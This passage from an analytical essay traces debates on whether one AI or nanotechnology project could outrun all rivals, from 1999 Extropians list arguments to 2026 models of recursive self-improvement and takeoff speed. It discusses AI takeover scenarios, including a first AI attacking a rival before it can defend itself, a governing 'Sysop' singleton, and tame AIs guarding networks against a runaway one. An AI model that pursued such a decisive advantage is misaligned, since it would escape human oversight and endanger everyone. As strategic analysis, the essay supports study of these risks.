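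In a later message, which den Otter quoted in August 1999, Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop nearly everything Drexler had written about within a year of the first assembler. The primitive stage might therefore last much longer than Brown's lead of a few weeks. If both figures were right, a second country would have its own assemblers while the leader's were still fairly crude, which is how Yudkowsky thought wars would start.

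Sandberg thought the danger zone had no upper end. He argued that the owners of a technology could take over the world only if they were far ahead of everyone else, and he thought the gaps between leading groups were shrinking because they all used the same data, bought expertise and shared ideas. Only a radical change, such as the automatic design of AI, would reverse this, and even then it was unclear how the new technology would fit into the economy.

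He also pointed out that a takeover would be hard to complete. If different kinds of omnipotence can appear arbitrarily fast, Sandberg wrote, "you will not remain god for long". By assumption, other people would have technology very close to breaking the leader's monopoly. The leader would have to find all of it, including lines of research that did not look dangerous, and missing any of it could be fatal.

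### Brown's four conditions

Brown agreed that the owner would have to be far ahead of everyone else. But he thought this could happen in principle if four conditions held at the same time:

1. Automated engineering is very easy.
2. People can manage the difficulty of designing nanotechnology.
3. Computers are very fast.
4. Nanotechnology is, for some reason, very hard to build.

The first three conditions make Drexler's design-ahead possible. The fourth delays the assembler, so the designs pile up, and the first group to get an assembler suddenly becomes much more powerful.

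The jump alone would not last, since a competitor that finished its own assembler would make the same jump. Brown answered that the leader would also use nanotechnology to make faster computers, and use those to design even faster ones. Its computers would then improve more quickly than anyone else's, and no rival could catch up until the leader reached the limits of what is possible.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because the leader's computers improve faster than its rivals' only while the rivals have no assembler. Once the rivals have one, their computers follow the same improvement curve, as Brown had said two days earlier. The lead is permanent only if the leader stops its rivals from getting an assembler or has already finished by the time they get one.

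Brown did not think this could happen, because he thought his conditions contradicted one another. Computers fast enough to design "smart matter" and "utility fog", materials made of vast numbers of tiny machines, would have to contain simpler nanotechnology, so the third condition fails if the fourth is true. He also doubted that anyone could design computers more than a few generations ahead of the ones they already had, so the stock of designs waiting to be built would be fairly modest.

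The contradiction is only partial. That morning Brown had described the scenario he was betting on, in which computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology arrive years before a general-purpose assembler. The two positions are compatible if specialised nanotechnology, which cannot build everything, comes first and makes the computers faster. He had also told Yudkowsky that many decades of improvement in ordinary manufacturing might be enough. In either case, the slow period before the assembler would give several groups time to get fast computers and fill their own design libraries.

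In late 1998 Brown had written that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and that a material like utility fog would have more distinct parts than our entire civilisation. Until someone broke this design bottleneck, he expected progress to come in "baby steps", with no group ever getting far ahead of the others. Easy automated engineering, the first condition he gave in January for a large lead, would break the bottleneck. So he had not really changed his mind between the two messages. He expected small leads as long as people did the designing, and thought a large one was conceivable if machines took over.

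In the same message he said he would not trust any single being with unlimited power. He preferred to reach the singularity through a large community of near equals who could restrain one another. Yudkowsky had said he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

### Sandberg's replies, and the argument about leaks

Sandberg answered Brown's scenario on 9 January with four objections, the first of which was financial. Whoever pays for expensive research will want a return, so the leader has to divide its resources between selling applications of the breakthrough and making further progress. Because Brown assumed that further progress would be cheap, Sandberg inferred that most of the resources would go to applications. This objection weakens Brown's case less than Sandberg suggested, because if further progress is cheap, a leader could spend a tenth of its resources on it and still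 improve faster than a rival that had no assembler.

Sandberg then said that Brown had treated the breakthrough as if it settled the matter. He expected another group to match it fairly soon, because that group would know it was possible and could pick up hints by watching the leader. Many more would follow. Brown could accept this, since he had assumed a lead of only a few weeks. The two men disagreed about what the leader would do with that time. Sandberg asked whether the board of directors of 3M, an American manufacturer, would really decide to take over the world by military force. This was a good question, because a company with shareholders seems unlikely to launch a global war within weeks of starting production.

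His third objection was that somebody inside the project might dislike what it was doing and leak the assembler. A leak would be especially serious because the assembler could copy itself, so a rival would need only one. His last objection was that if progress after the breakthrough soon reached physical limits, the leader would lose its advantage unless it had already won a strong market position, monopolised the technology or started on something else that the original technology couldn't provide. Sandberg thought the scenario was good enough for a few science fiction novels but hardly a basis for policy.

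Later that day Yudkowsky objected that Sandberg had misdescribed his view. He had said that the naive people at Foresight would publish and someone else would try to monopolise the technology, not that the group that made the breakthrough would try to monopolise it. He asked whether the American embargo on Iraq prevented Saddam Hussein from visiting Foresight's website. He also thought that weapons were already far enough ahead of defences to destroy civilisation, and that it was naive to pretend nobody would try to use nanotechnology for world domination.

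Sandberg answered on 11 January that it is quite tricky to monopolise something that many other people may also have downloaded. His example was the Church of Scientology's attempt to suppress the Fishman papers, court documents containing its secret teachings, after they had spread online. He asked whether the church could have suppressed them even if its members had the supernatural powers they believed in. He compared Yudkowsky's demand that active shields withstand nuclear weapons to asking an elevator's safety system to work when somebody blows up the building. He accepted that a shield is useless against a nuclear explosion, but pointed out that an attacker still has to know where to aim the weapon. He wanted a proper analysis of which defences work against which threats.

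Sandberg had the stronger argument about monopoly. If the designs are public, the would-be monopolist has no head start on anyone else who has read them, so publication makes a decisive lead less likely. But Yudkowsky's case for a quick kill required only that someone would try to gain a monopoly, and that the attempt or other countries' reaction to it would be catastrophic. Sandberg's point about downloads does not answer that fear and could increase it, because wider access means more people might try.

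### The first crystal

The members were also arguing about whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else without nanotechnology. On 7 January, in a thread called "Paths to Uploading", Brown listed six conditions and said that if any of them was false, there was no longer a problem. People would have to be able to write an AI that programs as well as they do. They would have to write it after computers had become much faster than the human mind, which he expected between 2010 and 2020, but before people had made much progress in raising human intelligence. Minds far more intelligent than ours would have to be possible, without requiring an explosive increase in computing power. Finally, the resources that a slower and less intelligent opponent needed to win would have to grow exponentially with the difference in intelligence and speed, until winning became impossible.

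If they were all true, the AI would at first write the same code as a human programmer, but much faster. It could do years of programming in days or even minutes, and people could no longer follow what it was doing. They would be safe if they shut it down at that point, but Brown thought the average researcher wouldn't. The AI would then work out how to use its spare computing power to think better as well as faster, and would soon go far beyond human experience.

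This resembles Brown's nanotechnology scenario, in which designs accumulate while nobody can build an assembler. Here, fast computers accumulate while nobody can write the right program. In both cases, whoever solves the remaining problem can immediately use everything that has accumulated. But the fast computers would be in laboratories and offices all over the world, so another group that wrote the program a month later would get a similar jump, unless the first AI had prevented it.

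Earlier that day, Sandberg had argued that if people could build a human-level AI, there would probably be others around, and "tame" AIs could guard computer systems against one that was growing out of control. The guards would know their own systems, unlike the intruder, and could cut the network connection if things went badly. Yudkowsky replied that a guard would have to be more intelligent than whatever it was guarding against, and that "in a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins". Such a solution holds more dissolved material than it can stably keep, so a crystal that forms in it grows quickly by drawing the material out. Sandberg answered, "But in a solution filled with small crystals, none can grow."

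The two images describe different starting points. If one AI begins to improve itself while nothing comparable exists, it can take whatever computers and money are available. If hundreds of AIs are nearly as good, each limits what the others can take. Which image fits depends on whether the first AI can grow enough before the next one appears. Yudkowsky privately thought the growth would take milliseconds, and said "hours or days" only because he thought people would dismiss the shorter time as an exaggeration. He also admitted that centuries were equally plausible if there was a bottleneck. His confidence that the first AI would win was therefore hard to justify from his own estimates.

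They also disagreed about how much intelligence can achieve without experience. Yudkowsky asked how long a modern person sent back a hundred thousand years would need to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. Sandberg wondered how well he could build waterwheels and steam engines, and said that even then he would be relying on things he already knew. He proposed leaving Yudkowsky on an island with a stupid survivalist to see who found more food. Yudkowsky said that a stumped AI could look things up on the internet, as he did. That is a fair reply for anything people have already written down, but the AI would still have to discover the rest by experiment, which would give its rivals time to respond.

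### Sharing or hoarding, June 1999

In June the Extropians discussed what the leaders would do with their advantage. Spike Jones had been reading the historians Will and Ariel Durant, who thought that freedom and equality were in a sense mutually exclusive. He worried that small differences between free people would lead to exponentially growing differences in technology, until perhaps a dozen people became immortal while the masses died. On 10 June Dan Clemmensen replied that one altruist among the immortals would be enough to spread the technology to everybody.

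Den Otter answered the next day that the other immortals might not allow it. They could agree to a ban like the one on the spread of nuclear weapons and threaten to destroy anyone who broke it, a terrible punishment for someone who could otherwise live forever. Near-perfect surveillance would let them stop any forbidden development on Earth. In November 1998 he had written that future technology could give one person the power of a nation. If someone like Hitler were the first to upload himself and expand, he could kill or enslave everyone else with impunity.

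Sandberg replied that spreading technology makes the leaders better off too. He compared it to the Marshall Plan, the American aid that rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War. The aid left everybody better off, even though it also increased Europe's capacity for destruction, and de Gaulle later boasted that French missiles could point in any direction, including at the United States. For den Otter to be right, each posthuman would have to be more dangerous than useful to the others. Sandberg thought posthumans would become more useful than dangerous to each other as their numbers grew, because a network becomes more valuable to its members when more people join. He also doubted that surveillance could work against a posthuman enemy. A defector could create new posthumans who broke the ban "of their own free will", leaving no trace of who had made them.

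On 13 June den Otter wrote that people share medicine because it is relatively harmless, but that nobody could control the uses of mature nanotechnology or enhanced intelligence once they had spread. Den Otter argued that someone would eventually use them for evil, and probably soon.

Den Otter's argument is strong if one person can destroy everyone. Suppose each owner of such a technology has one chance in a thousand of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 1 percent with a dozen owners and about 63 percent with a thousand, and no gains from trade would make up for the larger risk. Sandberg's argument is stronger if other people can contain the damage, as they usually can with existing technologies. So their underlying disagreement was about defence, as it had been between Sandberg and Yudkowsky in January.

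On 16 June Sandberg replied to Jones, who had imagined the inventor of an anti-ageing pill deciding whether to hoard it. Sandberg wrote that such pills were magic, and that a single person was not very likely to discover a simple solution to ageing. If an advance needs many people's work, many people will also know how it works, and no one can hoard it.

Den Otter still did not want anyone else to have a head start. In November 1999 he proposed that the members of a project should all upload and enhance themselves at the same time, since one person was unlikely to manage it alone. This would prevent any member from getting ahead of the others, but it would not reduce the group's lead over everyone else.

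### Which of the arguments need nanotechnology?

Brown's lead of a few weeks depends heavily on the assembler. A country that is a month ahead in designing aircraft still has to build factories, train workers and obtain metal, which usually takes much longer than a month. Without an assembler, even a project with brilliant designs could build them only at roughly the speed of ordinary industry. Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying also depends on nanotechnology. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, but nobody has yet built an assembler.

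Most of Sandberg's objections apply to any technology. Investors in medicines and computer chips also want their money back, and engineers learn a lot from seeing that a competitor has made something work. Leaks may matter even more for AI, since a stolen program can run on any suitable computer. His objection about physical limits applies wherever followers can reach the same limit as the leader, unless the leader has already stopped them.

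Brown's feedback argument, in which better computers design still better computers, holds for any technology that can do its own research. Sandberg's evidence that leads shrink comes from ordinary competition, and he named the automatic design of AI as the sort of change that could reverse the trend, so his evidence cannot settle that case. Without the assembler, Brown's argument is a claim about AI research, and it works only if automated research speeds up faster than other groups can copy the results.

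### From open source to a private team

Yudkowsky worked out his own strategy at much greater length in 1999 and 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He presented these dates as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely dates for success. He defined the goal as at least one being with greater than human intelligence and "enough power to prevent catastrophe".

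Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He therefore proposed that volunteers write the basic AI software and give it away. Companies would adopt it because it could help programmers write and debug ordinary software, and computing then accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. As companies made money from the software, they would improve it, and the seed AI project could use their improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to the web, where small teams wrote the basic standards and the rest of the world supplied the content. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the early work and rent supercomputers for the final program. He had earlier wanted to spread that program across the internet, but dropped the idea partly because it would attract public protest and regulation.

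Yudkowsky also worried about who would control the project. He feared that the institute's board would lose its nerve or meddle with the design when the seed AI was almost ready to run. His safeguard was to publish nearly everything, so that the engineers could threaten to take the code and leave. But a rival group could also take the nearly finished program and run its own version first, perhaps with goals he would have hated. The plan was a way to make AI arrive sooner, but it gave him little control over who would finish it.

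By March 2000 Yudkowsky was thinking more explicitly about an AI that would govern what others could do. In an argument with den Otter, he called it a "Sysop Mind", after the system operator who runs a computer network. He asked whether den Otter would be better off helping to design one than trying to upload himself before China started a nanotechnology war or Yudkowsky ran a seed AI. As described in the same thread, the Mind would let den Otter upload and upgrade himself but would limit what he could do afterwards. In Bostrom's terms, such an AI would be a singleton.

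After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to his plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The note said that the institute did not intend to develop the AI as open source and that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the open-source strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

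## How could a head start of months grow instead of shrink?

Brown expected the leading country to be a few weeks ahead of the next one, and a private team like Yudkowsky's could hardly have counted on more than a few months. A lead that short is worth very little in most industries. It could be worth much more in AI if progress became so fast that a lead of a few months was equivalent to a lead of decades in an ordinary industry. Whether the advantage would then keep growing depends on the shape of the growth curve.

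### The same lag on three curves

Suppose Alder and Birch, the companies from the first section, go through the same stages of development, with Birch always four months behind. Neither copies or hinders the other.

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between Alder's capability and Birch's is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, as in the first section. With a four-month lag, the ratio is about 1.26 if capability doubles once a year, 2 if it doubles every four months, and 16 if it doubles every month. The ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. If Alder is twice as capable as Birch this year, it will still be only twice as capable in ten years.

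For the ratio to grow, each doubling must take less time than the one before. A hyperbola is a simple curve with this property. Capability is 1/s, where s is the number of months Alder has left before the formula reaches infinity. Birch always has four months more, so the ratio of Alder's capability to Birch's is (s + 4)/s. It is 1.33 when Alder has twelve months left, 5 at one month, and 17 at a quarter of a month. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, but Alder could be far ahead before it does.

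A ceiling on capability instead shrinks the leader's relative advantage. Suppose capability doubles every four months at first and then levels off along an S-shaped curve, and Alder starts out twice as capable as Birch. Alder is 1.5 times as capable when it is halfway to the ceiling and 1.1 times as capable when it reaches 90 percent, and eventually the two are equal. Sandberg had this in mind in 1999 when he said that physical limits would erase a leader's advantage.

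On all of these curves, Birch reaches any given level exactly four months after Alder. So Alder has four months to use AI of a given level before Birch reaches it too, however large the ratio becomes.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) confused a lead in time with a lead in capability, an easy mistake that he later corrected. He argued that at several points in the last three hundred years, one country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of ten to a hundred, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead used to be. The exponential formula gives the same result, since dividing both the lag and the doubling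 time by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even if AI developed gradually.

His historical claim is plausible for warships and aircraft, though he admitted he was no historian. His assumption that everything relevant speeds up together is weaker. Germany in 1939 had thirty years of improvements in both factories and weapons, but a project four months ahead in software may have the same factories as everyone else.

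Kokotajlo himself found a different mistake, which was to assume that as progress accelerated, the leader's lead in time would probably lengthen. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) compares two rivals to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many ideas that its rivals lack to stay three years ahead. If most of its progress comes from discoveries that everybody can use, its lead in time shrinks. The fixed lag in the example of Alder and Birch is therefore quite a favourable assumption for the leader.

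### Takeoffs and past technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

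To get an idea of typical lags, he looked at six technologies that mattered to both Cold War superpowers for military reasons or prestige.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
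| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gap for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it. This is probably because the Soviet device of 1953 was a weaker design, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, about 36 months after the American one.

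Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six cases are weak support for this conclusion, especially since the longest gap is sixty times the shortest and half of the gaps are four months or less. The dates also mark only first demonstrations. A country that has tested one bomb is still far behind a country with hundreds, so the table may understate the leader's practical lead.

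Above all, the comparison assumes that lags in AI will resemble lags in rockets and bombs, which need special factories and materials. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer match. He gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. A lead of several years is possible even when the advance is a pure idea, at least if nobody outside knows there is anything to look for. Large software projects might be an even closer match, but Bostrom found it hard to give clear examples because companies release software in instalments and competing products do different things.

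He also doubts that lags can shrink to nothing. A rival that has chosen an inferior approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. One reader of Grace's summary questioned this, arguing that a government with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another reader answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own method would not win, and that the leader's code might not suit the follower's computers. Both obstacles are plausible, but neither would necessarily take months to overcome.

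A project may also gain a decisive advantage with a lead shorter than the takeoff itself, because most of the change may come at the end. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. The AI needs nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader gets there in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15.

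Grace noted that a six-month lead at the crossover may be hard to build up. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

The length of the takeoff disappears altogether from a simple model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*. They assume that two AI systems take equally long to take off and that the first will attack the second as soon as it can. Since the takeoff time is the same for both, it cancels out. The first AI wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 days, six days to prepare an attack and three to prepare a defence, the first AI is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, its chance is about 0.3 percent. (The model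 works equally well with weeks or months.)

Speed still matters in this model, because a more capable AI would presumably prepare faster. Suppose that in the last example both attack and defence took a tenth as long, but the lag was still 15 days. The result would reverse, because the first AI would need only three days to attack and the second would not be ready for more than fifteen.

### When does research feed on itself?

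Better AI speeds up research, but improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A leader can pull away only if the first effect is stronger than the second. In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into designing it divided by its "recalcitrance", his word for how hard it is to improve. Even if the AI does all the design work itself, its intelligence grows only exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, so it would stay ahead of a follower four months behind by a constant ratio.

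Bostrom gets explosive growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as the AI improves. Before the AI can contribute much, people put in a constant effort and its capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's own work doubles the total effort. Its capability then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its crossover level within 17.9 months of the crossover, and becomes infinite in the formula at 18 months. On these figures, a leader with a four-month head start would be about 1.2 times as capable as its follower at the crossover, 1.8 times a year later and 5.4 times 17 months after the crossover.

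Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and its weak point is the claim that recalcitrance falls. That claim follows from the historical pace of progress in chips and software only if the effort behind that progress was roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors which found that steady progress takes more and more effort. If that is right, improvements in chips were getting harder to find, and the industry kept up its pace by hiring more people to look for them.

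Models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own programs while the stock of chips stays the same, use software efficiency, which is easier to measure. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The returns parameter, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

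Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of the total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but 2^r times as many researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is exactly 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 17 and 24 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the series Yudkowsky gave in 1998, and the whole infinite series would take two years. If r is just above 1, the explosion is very slow. With r at 1.2, the series would take almost eight years.

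The same threshold determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. With r at 0.5, software efficiency rises in a straight line, so Alder's four-month lead makes it 1.5 times as efficient as Birch in month 12 but only 1.1 times as efficient in month 40. With r at 1 the ratio stays constant, and above 1 it grows. This assumes that neither company gets more chips or people, so all the growth comes from the software itself.

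If r is below 1, progress would therefore slow down even if Good's ultraintelligent machines did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their formal definitions because people use it for such different things. They ask whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

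*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, a "recursive reproduction number" that has to exceed 1. This resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which spreads when each case causes more than one other. A project could pass this threshold before anyone noticed its progress accelerating, and it could also progress quickly without passing it. Rivals who watch only how fast the leader has been improving may therefore get little warning that it is about to pull away.

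Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that works as long as both rates are steady. They assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which gives an r of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of yearly efficiency growth, including a factor of 2.5 for the main stage of training in the largest models and factors of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, these correspond to r values of about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. Progress would fizzle out at the lowest value and explode rapidly at the highest.

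The figure for effort is no more certain, because AI companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. If agents' work is growing very quickly, total effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and r is lower.

### Could a shortage of computing power prevent it?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, often by training models, and adding a thousand AI researchers does not add any chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its released models and the rest for experiments and other training. If a laboratory's chips are already fully occupied, its new AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for them.

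How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many AI researchers but has the same number of chips for experiments. If thinking and experiments count equally and each can partly make up for a lack of the other, research might go about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, research will not speed up at all. Even the first case halves r, the return that determines whether an explosion happens. A laboratory with an r of 1.5 when researchers and experiments grow together would have an r of 0.75 when only the number of researchers grows, which is below the threshold.

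Nobody has measured this well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of staff and computing power. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to give randomly chosen teams more people or more chips, though they recognise this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

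A related objection concerns the training of the final model. Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would be useless until a company had enough chips to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reply in the appendix to their paper. Companies have had more chips every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. The pattern may therefore reflect what researchers looked for rather than what they could have found. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to look for other methods, although nobody knows whether they would find any.

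A company can also buy more chips. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for computing power, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within a single firm without noticeably affecting the wider economy. The loop can also change the lag between companies. If Alder's better product lets it buy a larger share of the world's chips each year, Birch will fall more than four months behind. But the loop also helps a follower with richer owners. AI companies still get most of their money from investors, not customers, so a follower that investors believe in can buy chips almost as easily as the leader.

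Money cannot remove every obstacle. For example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends mainly on chips, the firm or country with the most chips will tend to win, even if it did not start with the best software.

AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take five hours each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The total falls from ten hours to just over five, less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it can and progress is then limited by the rest. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already gets 50 percent of a chip's possible performance can at most double its speed. The leader's advantage would increase during a spurt, but a follower could catch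 up while the leader was stuck.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and Shetty write that such agents are so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. A robot like this can clear the lower branches quickly without making the high ones easier to reach. This would hurt a leading company, because the next company to use such an agent would make its own easy improvements just as fast.

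None of these obstacles is certain to stop an acceleration. Two of the researchers behind the paper wrote a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They considered shortages of data, shortages of computing power for training and experiments, and limits on what AI can improve. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

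### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. If r is 1, those points must roughly double the laboratory's research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that each extra point must therefore increase research by about 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

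The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent. On this estimate, each doubling of efficiency leads to a little over half of another doubling.

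A loop of that strength would still speed up progress. In this simple model, extra chips and people would produce about 2.3 times as much progress as they would without the loop. If that cut capability's doubling time from four months to less than two, and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader's advantage would grow from twofold to nearly fivefold, then stay there. So feedback can help a leader considerably even if it never becomes self-sustaining.

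The estimate of 9 percent a point could easily be too high. It relies on Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own gains, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers, also self-reported, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points. Speeding up engineering also speeds up research by a smaller amount, since engineering is only part of the work.

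But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, the current figure would be about 19 percent a point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, the requirement falls from 15 percent to about 7, and the average of 9 would be enough. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. The calibration is some evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about whether it is doing so now.

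Spending offers another way to estimate the same thing. If a laboratory spends its money sensibly, the share it devotes to running AI systems that do research should reflect how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues combine this share with an older estimate of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one. On their numbers, running AI would have to account for at least half of research spending before the loop could sustain itself. The companies don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

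Most of the other figures also come from the companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the first release of Claude Code, its programming agent. The figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which also reports that each engineer adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an agent may write ten lines where a careful programmer would write two, and good ideas do not necessarily increase in proportion to code.

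Favaro and Clark's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that the model was beginning to contribute judgement as well as routine work. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the size of the gain depends on how much each decision mattered.

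Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart published by OpenAI of what its researchers spend on agents (Willison, 2026). The median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise at the end began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure how much research the agents accomplish, and it also rises when people switch to a more expensive model.

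Outside the companies, METR has tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. Interviews with two of the most active contributors, together with an AI model's estimates, suggested that people need about 16 hours and roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement. Much of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The agents made only small contributions.

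This is a demanding test because people had already found the easier improvements, but a leader in AI research would face the same difficulty. It also fits the mixed results in the companies' own reports. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this might change. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8 percent. If capability grew three times as fast, a head start that now makes the leader twice as capable as its rivals would make it eight times as capable. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent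 chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, but such a system need not lead to an explosion if r is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow fields where a computer can quickly check answers, such as programming, mathematics and the improvement of algorithms. They warn that companies with slightly different technical skill could then end up with very different capabilities and power. The leading company might be far ahead of its nearest rival in writing software and proving theorems, but hardly ahead in running a factory or negotiating with a foreign government.

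## Could a project that kept its advances to itself outrun everyone else?

A laboratory whose AI speeds up its research can sell or publish the results, which brings in money and goodwill, or it can keep them for its own researchers and hope to get ahead of its rivals. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued about explosive growth on the Extropians list in 1998, discussed this choice in a much longer exchange on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

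### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson started with tools that people use to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, all the tools improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had been big and lasting enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

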